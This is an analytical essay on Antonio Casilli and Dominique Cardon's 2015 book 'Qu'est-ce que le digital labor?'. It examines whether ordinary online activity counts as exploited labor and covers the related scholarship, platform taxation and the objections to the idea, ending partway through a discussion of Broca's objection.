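# Antonio Casilli and Dominique Cardon's debate in "Qu'est-ce que le digital labor?" (2015)

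## What is the book, and what do its two authors disagree about?

*Qu'est-ce que le digital labor ?* ("What is digital labor?") is a short French book by the sociologists Antonio Casilli and Dominique Cardon. INA, France's national audiovisual institute, published it in September 2015. Casilli holds that people are working when they post a photo, click "like" or type a search, because the company that owns the service draws value from what they do. Cardon thinks the language of factory work describes these activities poorly, because people go online to talk, share and win recognition, largely of their own accord.

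"Digital labor" is Casilli's term for the everyday activity of users on digital platforms. A platform here is a company's online service that connects groups, such as users and advertisers or drivers and passengers, and earns money from their exchanges or their data. Casilli counts the activity as work because it produces value, is covered by a contract and is measured.

### From a talk to a book

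The book is 104 pages long, according to Jean-Pierre Durand's 2016 review. Casilli's chapter comes first, on pages 10 to 42, and Cardon's contribution follows. Both probably began as talks. An October 2015 post on Casilli's site, casilli.fr, described the book as drawn from a "conférence" with Cardon, and Casilli's chapter, *Digital Labor* (2015), still refers to "mon intervention", a usual French phrase for one's turn at a seminar or conference. He finished the text between 4 December 2014, the date of a press article that is its latest dated reference, and 25 April 2015, when he put it in the open archive HAL. The chapter keeps some of the looseness of a talk. Casilli says at the start that he will build his definition in stages rather than fix it, and he revises it several times.

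In *New Book 'Qu'est-ce Que Le Digital Labor?'*, a message to the Association of Internet Researchers mailing list, Casilli (2015) announced the book as the first on the topic in French. He attached INA's press release, which made the same claim. The claim holds for books that use the term "digital labor", but French readers already had Marie-Anne Dujarier's *Le travail du consommateur* (2008), on the unpaid tasks that companies from McDonald's to eBay pass to their customers. Casilli relies on Dujarier's book. INA's publicists described the "implicit work" of every internet user and asked whether talk of participation, meaning voluntary contributions such as posts, comments and edits, hides the exploitation of billions of unpaid workers. They gave no sign that one of the two authors disagreed.

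INA continued the debate in a special issue of its magazine, *INA Global*. *Un numero speciale sul digital labor* (Casilli, 2016) lists eight articles in it, by academics, activists and one or two entrepreneurs. Cardon's is titled "Digital labor: une exploitation sans aliénation" (exploitation without alienation). Both terms come from Marx and recur throughout the dispute. Casilli used "exploitation" in 2015 to mean platform owners' appropriation of value that users produce. Alienation is the separation of workers from their work, its product, other people or themselves. People can plainly be exploited without being very alienated, and much of the dispute is about what follows if this is true of platform users.

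### What each author brought

Casilli was interested in labor before he studied the internet. He wrote his degree thesis in economics at Bocconi University in Milan, then moved in circles dominated by post-operaism, an Italian current of Marxist thought which holds that capitalism draws value from all of social life, not only from the workplace. He left Italy in 2001, when Silvio Berlusconi returned to power, and by his own account his interest in labor went dormant. In Paris he turned to the social study of the internet, first at EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences, and then at the engineering school Télécom ParisTech. According to Canal-U's biographical page *Casilli, Antonio A. (1972-....)*, he had led an EHESS seminar on digital cultures since 2009. His books from those years, listed on casilli.fr, include *Les Liaisons numériques* (2010) and a 2014 study with Paola Tubaro and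 Yasaman Sarabi that used computer simulation to argue against the idea that privacy was ending.

Casilli returned to the subject of labor through his research on trolls. By the early 2010s he mainly studied people whom other users regard as a nuisance or a danger: trolls, people behind fake accounts, Wikipedia vandals, and members of "pro-ana" groups around eating disorders. The press treated them as deviants, but Casilli wondered whether they might be a symptom of something collective, even a refusal of the terms on which people take part online. Then, around 2012, he noticed academic bloggers asking whether Facebook exploited its users. He reasoned that if taking part is work, disrupting it may sometimes resemble sabotage. He offers this as an intuition, and it is a bold one, since a troll may simply enjoy annoying people. But it explains why conflict is so prominent in his chapter and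 appears in its subtitle.

Cardon came to the debate from research on online participation. He was then at Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telecoms operator, and had written on democracy online. In "The Strength of Weak Cooperation" (2007), he and Christophe Aguiton tried to explain what was new about Web 2.0, the generation of sites whose users supply the content. They described people sharing material individually first and cooperating afterwards, whereas enthusiasts' talk of online "communities" implied that people first formed a group with a shared aim and then produced something together. For example, someone puts photographs online and labels them for their own purposes, with very little commitment to anyone. The site makes the labels public and links them to other people's, so strangers find one another's pictures. This produces cooperation out of many small self-interested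 acts that nobody planned as a joint effort.

In one of his working definitions, Casilli describes digital labor as a contribution of low intensity and low expertise that companies exploit through algorithms and data mining. He and Cardon had both been looking at much the same behavior, slight, scattered acts that a technical system gathers into something useful, but Cardon was interested in what users could make of the arrangement and Casilli in who profits from it. Casilli's chapter cites the 2007 article to support a passage on the *sublimes*, the elite workers of the nineteenth century who could choose when, how and for whom to work. He argues that earlier research pictured internet users as their heirs, whereas the typical digital laborer is much more precarious.

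### Gifts, amateurs and crowds

That earlier research had flourished for about two decades. In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), Yochai Benkler studied people who produce things together outside firms, often without pay. Howard Rheingold's *Smart Mobs* (2002) was about crowds that coordinate through mobile technology, and *Le sacre de l'amateur* (2010), by the French sociologist Patrice Flichy, was about the skilled hobbyists whom the internet had brought into public view. Casilli complains, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that such work turned amateurs, fans and hackers into "heroic subjects" moved by a wish to share.

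In a gift economy, people give without setting a price and expect recognition or a return gift. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who did not see gifts as simple kindness. In the potlatch, a ceremony of the American Northwest coast, rivals competed by giving things away. Casilli credits Richard Barbrook, who wrote "The Hi-Tech Gift Economy" (1998), with starting a line of research that kept this competitive side and treated online giving as self-interested and as a reflection of social conflict. Casilli considers this research related to his own approach. He therefore does not deny that people give, but he criticizes researchers who studied online generosity for overlooking the companies that were getting rich from it at the time.

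### How the criticism moved from ownership to labor

In *Les deux critiques du capitalisme numérique*, some months before the book appeared, Sébastien Broca (2015) offered an explanation of why people began to take this charge seriously only around 2010. He borrowed his scheme from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello, who argued that capitalism renews itself by absorbing criticism, after which critics have to find new grounds for criticism.

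The first criticism in Broca's history concerned ownership. From the 1980s, firms that sold software, music or medicines relied on intellectual property to charge far more for each copy than it cost to make. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected that owning information was harmful in itself, and programmers wrote software that anyone could use, copy and change. In the late 1990s, advocates of "open source" presented the same practice as good business. IBM released a lot of code from 1999 and assigned employees to open projects. Red Hat gave its software away, sold installation, maintenance and advice, and passed a billion dollars in revenue. By 2014, company employees were writing 85 percent of the code of Linux, the best-known free operating system.

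Google and Facebook then built businesses that were open in a looser sense, keeping their core technology closed but letting the public supply content and data. Older firms had tried to raise the prices of their products, while these newer ones lowered the cost of their inputs, above all labor. A critic who cared only about access to information had little to object to, as Stallman showed in Paris in January 2010. An audience member asked him about MySQL, a free database program whose parent company had sold for a billion dollars, while hundreds of outside developers who had added to its value received nothing. Stallman answered that he did not care, because only economic value was at stake and nobody had lost any freedom.

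In 2005 the blogger Anil Dash complained that Yahoo, the owner of the photo site Flickr, showed advertisements around his pictures and shared none of the income. Caterina Fake, Flickr's co-founder, replied that other people's attention mattered more than any other reward. In 2011 AOL paid $315 million for *The Huffington Post*, a news site that had grown partly on the work of unpaid bloggers. Some of the bloggers, led by Jonathan Tasini, sued for $105 million. A New York court rejected their claim in March 2012, ruling that they had known all along that they would not be paid.

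Broca's sequence is persuasive about the timing but a little less persuasive about where the idea came from. Tiziana Terranova published her essay on "free labor" in 2000, before Flickr or Facebook existed. Broca answers that the rise of sites whose content came from users gave her argument a wider reach. That seems right, but it means the new business models explain the second criticism's audience more than its content. Much of that content came from the same Italian Marxism in which Casilli had spent his youth. Casilli.fr (2015) has the slides from a seminar on digital labor and digital capitalism that Casilli and Broca gave together in autumn 2015.

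### Free labor and the sale of audiences

Terranova's title plays on two senses of "free", unpaid and unforced. Her examples were building websites, modifying software, and reading and writing on mailing lists. People did these things willingly, often with pleasure, and companies profited from them. In a later conclusion to the essay, from 2013, Terranova, who did most to launch the idea, conceded that calling such participation "labor" had been more a political choice than a description of an indisputable reality. Her concession leaves open what would make the description true.

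A field formed around her argument at a 2009 conference at the New School in New York, "The Internet as Playground and Factory". Trebor Scholz edited the proceedings, published in 2012 as *Digital Labor*. Christian Fuchs, an Austrian media scholar who took part, became the most systematic Marxist of the group. He built on Dallas Smythe, a Canadian theorist who argued in 1977 that commercial broadcasters produce audiences and sell them to advertisers. Smythe held that viewers work while they watch, since no company would pay for an advertising slot without their attention. Fuchs added that internet users also make the content and the data, and concluded that their exploitation is infinite.

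Marx's rate of exploitation is *s*/*v*, where *s* is the value workers produce beyond their wages and *v* is the value of the wages. If a worker spends four hours of an eight-hour day covering the wage and four producing a surplus, the rate is 4/4, or 100 percent. The ratio grows without limit as *v* approaches zero, and a Facebook user receives no wage. This result means less than it seems to, because it is the same for a person who clicks once a month and a person who posts all day, and because it counts the free service as no payment, which is one of the points in dispute.

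Smythe and Fuchs had in mind a business with two sets of customers, which economists call a two-sided or multi-sided market. On one side, people use a free search engine or social network, and the company records what they look for, whom they know and which pictures hold their attention. It then uses software to sort them by probable interests. On the other side, advertisers pay to reach a chosen group, such as people who recently searched for hiking boots. Users' posts and photographs keep other users on the site, where they see more advertisements and leave more data, and the company uses their clicks to improve both the service and the targeting.

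Casilli describes the last step as the sale of databases of personal information to advertisers. For Google and Facebook this is only loosely accurate, because advertisers mainly buy a place in front of the right people, while the company keeps the data. But revenue still depends on what users do, as Casilli's argument requires. A site that nobody used would have nothing to sell. Broca, though sympathetic, doubts that contributing to value is enough to make using a site count as work. He suggests that a better test might be whether producers lack control over the conditions and products of their activity, and expects that fewer online activities would then qualify.

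### Why the title is half in English

The obvious French translation of "digital labor" is *travail numérique*, but Casilli rejects it because, he argues, it makes French speakers think of the engineers and other specialists at technology companies. He wants a name for something that takes place in ordinary social life, outside recognized workplaces, and not for the work of assembling phones and computers in factories abroad. A foreign term is less likely to make readers think of a conventional job. Years later he added a pun, which *Cannibal Machine*, a review of his 2019 book in La Vie des idées, explains: "digital" labor is also work done with the finger, which counts, points and clicks.

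Françoise Laugée, in a review that Casilli excerpted on casilli.fr (2016), agreed that French had no equivalent yet for "digital labor", but others used "travail numérique". INA's own publicists put the phrase in quotation marks in the first sentence of their press release. The philosopher Stéphane Haber, in *Actualité et transformation du concept d'exploitation*, uses it without hedging, both for the public's voluntary contributions to websites and for the work of the badly paid pieceworkers who keep the online world running.

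Casilli's term is equally broad. It covers unpaid posts and searches, driving for Uber, and microwork. Microwork consists of small standardized online tasks, such as labeling an image, that clients pay for by the piece, often at a few cents each. He can group these activities together because he distinguishes labor from employment. French courts usually recognize an employee by subordination to another party's orders, control and sanctions. Scholars of digital labor do not require an employment contract to call an activity work, and look first at who produces value and who keeps it.

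## Why does Casilli say that ordinary online activity is work?

Casilli gives three reasons for treating people's everyday activities on phones and websites as work. These activities produce value, which the owners of large technology companies appropriate. They fall under a contract, because anyone who opens an account accepts terms of use that impose obligations and limits. And platforms measure them with indicators of popularity, reputation and status. In his view, every post, every photo and even every connection to a service meets all three conditions.

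Facebook's terms of use give some support to the contractual condition. In *How Less Alienation Creates More Exploitation?*, the Israeli sociologist Eran Fisher (2012) quotes terms that forbade users to give false personal information and required them to keep their contact details up to date. Facebook's advertisers pay to use accurate personal details, so these clauses look a little like quality control. The measurement condition fits less well. A foreman counts pieces to set pay or dismiss people, whereas users mostly learn from a count of "likes" how much their friends enjoyed a picture.

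It is easy to meet all the conditions. A shopper with a supermarket loyalty card gives the chain valuable data, has agreed to its terms and has a points total. Casilli would probably accept this example. Following Dujarier, he says that IKEA sells its customers the privilege of assembling their own furniture, and that customers act as trainers when they teach others to use a device and as foremen when they rate a company's staff. But then "labor" covers much of what any customer does, and internet use is only a large example of it.

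### A definition that keeps growing

Casilli first describes digital labor as the reduction of people's "liaisons numériques", their digital ties, to a moment in production. A friendship conducted on Facebook, for example, also helps produce something Facebook can sell. He explained the mechanism better in an interview published in English as Coded Publics' *The production of value online is always collective* (2016). When someone publishes a photograph, other people look at its subject, while the platform's software reads the date, place, camera and network address. The company can turn this data into commercial value.

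Casilli argues that digital labor can require so little effort and skill that a click or a terse comment is enough. He even suggests that its purest form may be simply being online, since a search query, a login or a phone synchronizing in someone's pocket all add to databases and help tune algorithms.

Casilli next turns to physical work. Uber drivers supply their own cars and have no guaranteed income. Airbnb hosts have lost their homes for breaking subletting rules, with no protection from the company. Casilli also asks who is responsible if a person hired through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, gets hypothermia after queuing for thirteen hours to buy someone else's iPad. Yet in his last definition, digital labor is "eminently cognitive" informal activity that people carry out through digital devices and that companies capture and appropriate in a market. His example is a playlist, where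 a person with no special training turns a heap of songs into something coherent that others will want to share.

These formulas do not fit together very well, because synchronizing a phone is hardly cognitive work and driving passengers all night is not a low-intensity contribution. Casilli develops his definition mostly by adding cases, and their clear common feature is that a platform makes money from them.

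### The same label, paid and free

Casilli's best argument comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for microwork where tasks pay from a few cents to a few dollars. Amazon named it after a fake eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that had a human player inside. In the crowdsourcing of the 2000s, a company might ask the public for a new molecule or a car design and pay only the winner, but on Mechanical Turk it can order very simple work from hundreds of thousands of people. Casilli compares this work with the fragmented industrial labor that Georges Friedmann described in his 1956 book *Le travail en miettes* ("work in crumbs"). He says the assembly line made workers extremely specialized, whereas "Turkers" do standardized tasks that anyone could do, and that they might do themselves for fun at another time of day.

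In 2014 or early 2015, Casilli wrote that these jobs existed because even the most advanced AI was poorly suited to making playlists or recognizing faces in photographs. Software now does both routinely. Even then, his explanation was hard to reconcile with another passage in his chapter, where he described how internet users' unpaid answers were helping Google develop facial recognition.

Those answers came from reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from automated programs. At first it showed distorted words, and users who deciphered them helped digitize texts for Google Books. Later versions had users enter street numbers to improve Google Street View, or match and tag images to tune Google's computer vision. Casilli calls this the same type of digital labor that people are paid to do on Mechanical Turk, except that reCAPTCHA users do it for free.

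A Turker who correctly says whether a photograph shows a bus earns a few cents. Someone who gives the same answer while logging in to a ticket site gets to the next page. The label is equally useful in both cases, so both activities meet the value condition equally well. The contractual element is weaker in the second case, because the Turker signed up to do tasks for money, while the ticket buyer came to deal with another company and any agreement with Google is incidental. The measurement is weaker too. A client can reject a Turker's answer, and rejections count against the worker later, but the ticket buyer passes a single check and gains no popularity, reputation or status from it. Casilli's best example therefore depends almost entirely on the value condition to count as work.

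The comparison shows that an unpaid act can still be productive, since a label worth three cents to a company is worth no less when the company gets it for free. Whether a productive act is also labor is a separate question. A motorist whose phone reports a slow speed improves everyone's traffic map, but few people would call that work.

Casilli replied in the Coded Publics interview that women's work at home was also invisible, and that it took long struggles from the 1960s to the 1980s to win recognition for it. The parallel works much better for image labels, which Google would otherwise have to buy, than for the motorist, who makes no extra effort. In the same interview, Casilli said that the question "is posting on Facebook working?" made him uncomfortable, and that his central point was how far the digital economy depends on hidden, undeclared and sometimes unpaid work. That claim is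 easier to defend, because the industry can depend on such work even if not every click counts as work.

### Merchandise and workers

Casilli also justifies the word "labor" by comparing internet users to a broadcast audience, which Dallas Smythe described as merchandise. Casilli says users are both merchandise, because companies sell access to them, and workers, because they produce the data that makes the access valuable. He therefore changes the saying "if it's free, you're the product" to "if it's free, you're working there".

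He says this double status differs substantially from Smythe's case, but Fisher attributes both parts of it to the older theory. Smythe thought that viewers worked by learning to want particular brands. In 1986 Sut Jhally and Bill Livant argued that the watching itself was the work and the programs were the wage. If five minutes of advertising pay for an hour of programs and the station shows twelve, the other seven minutes are surplus, and the station keeps the proceeds. A station can increase the surplus by showing more advertisements or aiming them better, but viewers dislike advertisements, and audience research is expensive and gives only statistical estimates.

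In Fisher's account, social networks go beyond these limits. People stay on Facebook to talk to their friends, and in January 2010 the average American user spent more than seven hours there. They also sort themselves for advertisers by giving their age and location, describing their tastes, holding conversations that companies can analyze, and revealing through "likes" and links which people and brands they care about. Much of this information would not exist if people did not use the site, so Fisher thinks a factory is a better metaphor for Facebook than a warehouse. This supports Casilli better than the double status does, because users contribute their attention, as viewers do, and also produce new information.

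Casilli concedes that users cannot tell when they are working and when they are enjoying a free service. The labor movement once demanded eight hours for work, eight for education and eight for rest, and he says the formula is now 24/24/24 because people do all three all the time. He means this as a criticism of platforms, but it is also a problem for his theory, because if neither users' experience nor their hours distinguish work from leisure, the only test left is whether the company earns revenue from the activity. Fisher reports a similar objection from Brett Caraway, who complained that Smythe's framework cannot separate leisure from work or coerced labor from free labor.

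### Exploited and happy

If users are workers, they are unusually contented, and Fisher argues that the business depends on this. Television viewers are passive and anonymous, so they are highly alienated, but broadcasters can exploit them only to a limited extent. On Facebook, people express themselves, keep up with friends and have more control over what they make, although they do not legally own it. The more they do this, the less alienated they are and the more data they produce. Exploitation therefore increases as alienation falls, and Facebook has to reduce its users' alienation in order to exploit them.

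Casilli adopts Fisher's thesis but compares social media with the first industrial revolution instead of television. He says that alienation was high then and exploitation low, because factories needed many people over a long time to produce relatively little value. This works only if "exploitation" means the amount of value extracted. Marx measured it as the ratio of surplus value to wages, and by that measure a mill with long hours and very low pay could exploit its workers severely. Fisher's comparison with television is therefore safer.

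Others each dispute one half of Fisher's thesis. PJ Rey, an American sociologist whose blog posts helped draw Casilli to the subject in 2012, thinks that exploitation has stayed constant and finds it remarkable how little alienation accompanies it. Krüger and Johanssen (2014), in *Alienation and Digital Labour*, find the thesis "too neat" because Fisher simply accepts that posting and chatting reduce alienation. Fisher's own article offers evidence for their objection. He describes how Facebook's profile form asks for a person's religion, political views and sources of inspiration, which forces users to define themselves in categories that the company chose.

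One of Casilli's two explanations for users' good mood comes from the Italian philosopher Carlo Formenti, whose *Felici e sfruttati* ("Happy and exploited") appeared in 2011. In this view, contentment is an ideological screen that stops people from recognizing their condition. Castrucci (2011), who reviewed the book in the newspaper *Il Manifesto*, describes it as a deliberately polemical work which argues that capital seizes goods people had shared outside the market and exploits the free labor of millions. This explanation makes the theory hard to test, because happy and unhappy users would both count as evidence for it.

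The other explanation is that alienation has changed its form. Users remain close to their friends and to themselves, but they lose control of their data, and so of the product of their work. This is easier to check, because one can ask whether people are able to move, delete or withhold what they produce. Casilli cites James Reveley for this explanation, but Reveley's views fit poorly with Casilli's argument. In *Understanding social media use as alienation*, Reveley (2013) calls the supposed trade-off between alienation and exploitation "inherently problematical". In *The exploitative web*, Reveley (2013) goes further and says that it is a category error to call users exploited in Marx's classical sense. He would start from the effect of social media on the value of labor-power, which for Marx is roughly what it costs to keep a wage earner able to work. Any extra exploitation then arises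 indirectly, between wage earners and their employers, and Facebook could have a large effect on that relationship even if its users are not its workers.

### Saboteurs and plaintiffs

Casilli says work also involves social relations that can turn into conflict, and he returns to the idea that trolling can be sabotage. He describes trolls as users without a voice who act out of distress at how companies run the internet, and who are mostly unorganized but can quickly form bands. His example of a more political band is Anonymous, the loose network that became famous in 2010 and 2011. It flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working, which he likens to a sit-in, and leaked private companies' data, which he likens to forced collectivization.

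Casilli gives little evidence for comparing trolls to saboteurs. He cites Gabriella Coleman's book on Anonymous and a seminar of his own, but he quotes no trolls and gives no figures. Anonymous is also a doubtful example, because its best-known attacks of that period hit payment companies that had cut off WikiLeaks, and the grievance was about censorship, not unpaid posting. The analogy may fit some trolls, but the chapter doesn't explain how to tell sabotage from bullying.

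Casilli has better examples of people who act as if they were workers. Turkers used a site called Dynamo to put their grievances to Amazon. In 2014, 25,000 people joined the Europe-vs-Facebook lawsuit and asked for €500 each. American users sued over "sponsored stories", advertisements in which Facebook used people's names and pictures to sell products to their friends. Casilli reads the privacy cases as labor disputes that are brought as privacy claims because the law gives digital laborers no status of their own. *Class Struggles in the Digital Frontier*, an analysis of the sponsored-stories case, gives this reading some support. It found that the plaintiffs were trying to redefine their participation as work. They demanded full control of their information and a larger share of the value they produced. Still, they may have been objecting specifically to the use of their faces in advertisements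 rather than to unpaid labor.

### What should users get back?

The obvious remedy for unpaid work is to pay people for it, and Casilli reports two proposals for doing so. Andrew Ross, a left-wing scholar, proposes a real wage. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, proposes micro-royalties, because he believes that fundamental rights can no longer protect personal data and that only commercial law can give people control over it. Under his proposal, every message, click or share would earn its author a tiny fee, much as a patent earns royalties.

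Casilli calls Lanier's plan unreasonable because it would create what some call a "repugnant market", like the trade in organs, and would require private property in personal data. The comparison with organs is not very good, since a person who sells data still has it afterwards. His stronger objection is that data about one person is nearly always data about others too, as with a contact list. In the Coded Publics interview he adds that his own data has value only through its links to other people and pages, and that paying for contributions one by one suits the platforms, because it splits users up and usually leaves them with very little. This part of his criticism of Lanier would also count against Ross's wage if each user drew one individually.

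Casilli concludes that what came out of the commons should go back to it. He favors a basic income, which he had defended at a summer school in August 2014, but he declines to develop the idea in the chapter. A basic income is an odd form of compensation for online work, because people who never go online would receive as much as people who post all day. The labor argument can justify taking the money from platforms, but giving it to everyone needs a separate justification.

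The remedy he explains most fully is a tax. *Mission d'expertise sur la fiscalité de l'économie numérique* (Collin and Colin, 2013), a study four French ministers had commissioned from two senior officials, found that the large digital companies paid almost no tax in the countries where most of their users lived. Under the usual treaties, a state can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which means premises and staff. Collin and Colin proposed that a company should count as having one in any country where it does business using data from the regular and systematic tracking of that country's internet users. This change needed agreement in Europe and at the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that writes the model tax treaty. In the meantime, they wanted a French tax based on the principle of "prédateur-payeur" (the predator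 pays), modeled on "the polluter pays". It would fall on companies that kept users' data to themselves and made it hard for users to take it elsewhere.

Casilli argues that recognizing an establishment on the basis of users' data means recognizing users' digital labor. The officials, Collin and Colin, did not go that far. They put "travail gratuit" (free work) in quotation marks and described users as quasi-collaborators and volunteers. They also argued that public spending on schools, welfare and networks makes users' activity possible, so companies that profit from that activity should contribute. A state can tax value that arises on its territory, as it taxes oil, without deciding that anyone worked to produce it.

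French politicians took up the reasoning about value. A report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, later stated in a heading that digital companies' production rests on users' free contribution, which existing tax law could not reach. Since 2019 France has taxed turnover from certain online services at 3 percent. According to IBFD's *Constitutional Court in France Validates Digital Services Tax*, the tax applies to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and €25 million in France. Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Tax Derided by Trump Is Backed by French Court* (2025) reported that the government expected it to raise €774 million in 2025. Collin and Colin had wanted to tax profits in the long run, rather than turnover. Companies owe the tax whether or not they let users take their data elsewhere.

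In November 2026 the European Union was considering its own 3 percent tax, which the US government opposed and Ireland threatened to block. Guyot (2026), in *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%*, points out that Google's advertising service and sellers on Amazon have already passed on the cost of a comparable levy in France. The platforms' customers are therefore paying some of the money that was supposed to come back from the platforms.

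## Why does Cardon reject this description, and do his objections hold?

Cardon remarked, "Internet était sympa, il ne l'est plus" (the internet used to be nice, and it no longer is). Beraud (2017), in *Du travail à façon de la multitude au coopérativisme*, quotes the line to introduce a wave of critical writing that treats users' contributions as a source of profit for platforms, or even as alienated labor. Cardon's remark makes good sense as a comment on the people who write about the internet. Someone posting holiday photographs was doing much the same thing in 2005 and 2015, but scholars who would have praised this as participation in 2005 were more likely to call it exploitation ten years later.

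Cardon described the theoretical side of this change in his textbook *Culture numérique* (2019). In a review of the book, *La culture numérique selon Dominique Cardon*, Cavallari (2019) reports that Cardon contrasts two theories of what people do online. Toni Negri, a leading figure in the Italian Marxism of Casilli's youth, held that some of what the "multitude" makes together escapes the market and never turns into market value. The newer theorists of digital labor think nothing online escapes it. In Cardon's summary, they believe that simply being on the internet means taking part in a general mechanism that puts everyone to work, and therefore being exploited. This summary is fair to Casilli's boldest definition, which counts merely being online as labor, but less fair to his more cautious remarks in the Coded Publics interview.

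A change of mood among intellectuals doesn't make the new theory wrong, and Cardon's textbook contains a good reason for the change. In 2006 Microsoft was the only computing company among the ten most valuable firms on the stock market. By 2016 Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft held the top three places, with Amazon and Facebook sixth and seventh. Google took 90 percent of its revenue from advertising, and Facebook 97 percent. The internet had changed too, and Casilli complains that earlier researchers were slow to notice this.

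### Pleasure, gifts and profit

Cardon's earlier research suggests a more direct objection. The Flickr users in his 2007 article with Aguiton labeled photographs for their own purposes, and nobody set them a task. If labor means doing something because someone else wants it done and pays or compels you to do it, then most of what people did on Flickr was not labor. They posted because they enjoyed it, wanted people to notice them, or had a friend who posted too.

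Casilli already accepts most of this in his chapter, which precedes Cardon's in the book, and even concedes that users cannot tell work from enjoyment. He asks who makes money from the photograph, and the reason for posting it doesn't settle that. Enjoyment can't rule out labor anyway, since plenty of nurses and professional footballers love what they do. The two authors hardly contradict each other on the facts, since Cardon explains why people act and Casilli explains who profits. They disagree about what "labor" means. Cardon's objection succeeds only if the meaning of the word includes a person's reasons for acting, which Casilli has to deny for his theory to hold.

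A related argument is that helping people online is a form of gift. Suppose a woman answers a stranger's question about a broken boiler on an online forum. The stranger thanks her, other members admire the answer, and one of them may help her next month. For Mauss, a gift obliges the recipient, so if anybody owes her something, it is the other members. The company that runs the forum never asked her for anything. Calling its advertising income her unpaid wages treats a debt among members as a debt the company owes her.

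This is persuasive about wages, but a third party that profits from other people's gifts may still owe the givers something. Peirot (2016), in *Normes et formes de l'interet et du desinteressement*, finds the same tension around Airbnb, between a culture of contribution that draws on the gift and feels liberating, and a capitalism that turns social ties into goods for sale. The bloggers who sued *The Huffington Post* are a useful test because they had given their articles away for free. The sociologist Maud Simonet notes that writers on digital labor came to treat the suit as the model of revolt against unpaid work online, although the bloggers lost.

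The court reasoned that the bloggers had always known nobody would pay them, which is close to a legal version of the gift argument. That reasoning defeats the claim to back pay, but the gift argument doesn't address whether the owners deserved to keep everything AOL paid for the site. Rejecting back pay does little to weaken Casilli's position, since he doesn't want users to be paid individually anyway.

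### Free to post, and useful to the company

Cardon concedes a surprising amount to Casilli by titling his article for *INA Global* "une exploitation sans aliénation". The phrase is close to Fisher's account of Facebook, which Casilli adopts, where exploitation rises as alienation falls. Both men can therefore agree that users have real freedom in what they write and whom they talk to. Cardon objects that the word "labor" hides this freedom because it brings to mind a foreman and a shift. Casilli answers that users lose control over the data their activity leaves behind.

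The post-operaist economist Carlo Vercellone has a better answer. In *Les plateformes de la gratuité marchande* (2020), he agrees that users cooperate largely on their own initiative, and argues that the business depends on it. Industrial firms planned their workers' hours, movements and order of tasks. Google and Facebook have to encourage and channel their users but otherwise leave them alone, because people who interact freely produce more and better data.

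Vercellone compares this with what Marx called formal subsumption. In early capitalism, a merchant might profit from weavers without changing how they wove, whereas under the "real" subsumption of the factory, the owner redesigned the work itself. On this view, users can be both autonomous and exploited, so pointing to their freedom does not refute Casilli.

Vercellone also argues that the freedom has limits. A Facebook user does not own the account, and the company can close it at any time. The terms of use give Facebook a free, worldwide and transferable license to whatever the user posts. Vercellone compares this to the wage contract, in which workers give up ownership of what they make. The resemblance is partial, because Facebook's license is non-exclusive and the user can still publish the same photograph elsewhere, whereas a car worker has no claim to the finished car. The power to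 exclude someone is also not specific to employers, since landlords can evict tenants.

### Does the value come from users or from algorithms?

Cardon does argue, in *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes* (2015), that data acquires meaning for users and value for platforms when a mechanism aggregates, compares, filters or ranks it. Vercellone found the passage in an article by Sébastien Broca, who had used it to support a stronger claim. In the extracts that Vercellone quotes, Broca says that users supply only the raw material, while algorithms programmed by other workers carry out the essential operations. In his account, the user becomes an auxiliary of the algorithm, indispensable but fairly subordinate.

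Broca (2017), in *Le digital labour, extension infinie ou fin du travail ?*, connects the rise of digital labor studies with two trends. People describe more and more social activities as labor, and algorithmic automation matters more and more to the economy. These trends are in tension, because scholars are applying the word "labor" to smaller and smaller acts while machines take over more of the processing that gives those acts their value. Nick Srnicek, who wrote *Platform Capitalism*, goes further than Broca and treats users' activity as a natural source of data, as the ground is a source of oil.

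Vercellone gives several replies, which vary in quality. He argues that algorithms, like any machine, are past labor in a fixed form and cannot create new value. This follows from Marx's theory of value, so it will convince people who already accept that theory. He also appeals to national accounting, where net value added is the price of a product minus the cost of the inputs a firm bought and the wear on its equipment. But that figure includes profits as well as wages, and the accounting convention doesn't identify who created the value.

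Vercellone argues against Srnicek that oil is a stock lying underground, whereas data is a flow that people generate continuously, which he considers the plainest possible evidence that data comes from labor. But a continuous flow isn't necessarily the product of labor, since a river also flows continuously and can drive a mill without being a worker. His argument depends instead on the fact that data comes from people, which brings back the original question of which human activities count as work.

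His historical comparisons are better. Coal miners only supplied a raw material, yet it would be absurd to call their part in the industrial revolution secondary. Sociologists described assembly-line workers as mere appendages of machines designed by engineers, but no one denied that their repetitive work produced value. So Broca cannot conclude that users contribute little just because their role is auxiliary. But miners and assembly-line workers were indisputably working, so their example shows that auxiliary work can be valuable without settling whether an auxiliary activity is work.

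Network economics gives some support to Cardon's emphasis on aggregation. Vercellone cites Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. If that value is *V* = *kn*², where *n* is the number of users and *k* is a constant, one more user adds about 2*kn*. A company that paid each of its *n* users that amount would pay 2*kn*² in total, twice the value of the whole network. The total is too high because each user's contribution depends on the other users, so adding up the contributions counts every connection twice.

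This creates a difficulty for Vercellone himself, who says that users are exploited even by the standard of neoclassical economics, because they are paid nothing and so receive less than their marginal product, meaning what one more contributor adds. If Metcalfe's law holds, no network could pay all its users their marginal product, so by that standard even a cooperative that shared out every cent would be exploiting its members.

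Vercellone is more convincing in his conclusion, where he says that most of the surplus arises from users' interaction and not from any single "like" or search. Casilli shares this view, which is one of his reasons for opposing micro-royalties. He and Cardon therefore agree that a single click is worth next to nothing. They disagree about whether the credit for the aggregate belongs to the users or to whoever built the systems that rank and sort. Each side's share can't be calculated, because the systems depend on users for material to rank and most of that material is useless until it is ranked.

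### Can people work without knowing it?

Broca's other objection, again as Vercellone quotes it, is that the theory's broad use of "labor" conflicts with both common sense and the modern philosophical definition of work as conscious and voluntary activity. This objection reflects a worry about scholars who tell contented people that they are being exploited. Casilli invites that worry in his chapter when he borrows Formenti's view that users' happiness is an ideological screen.

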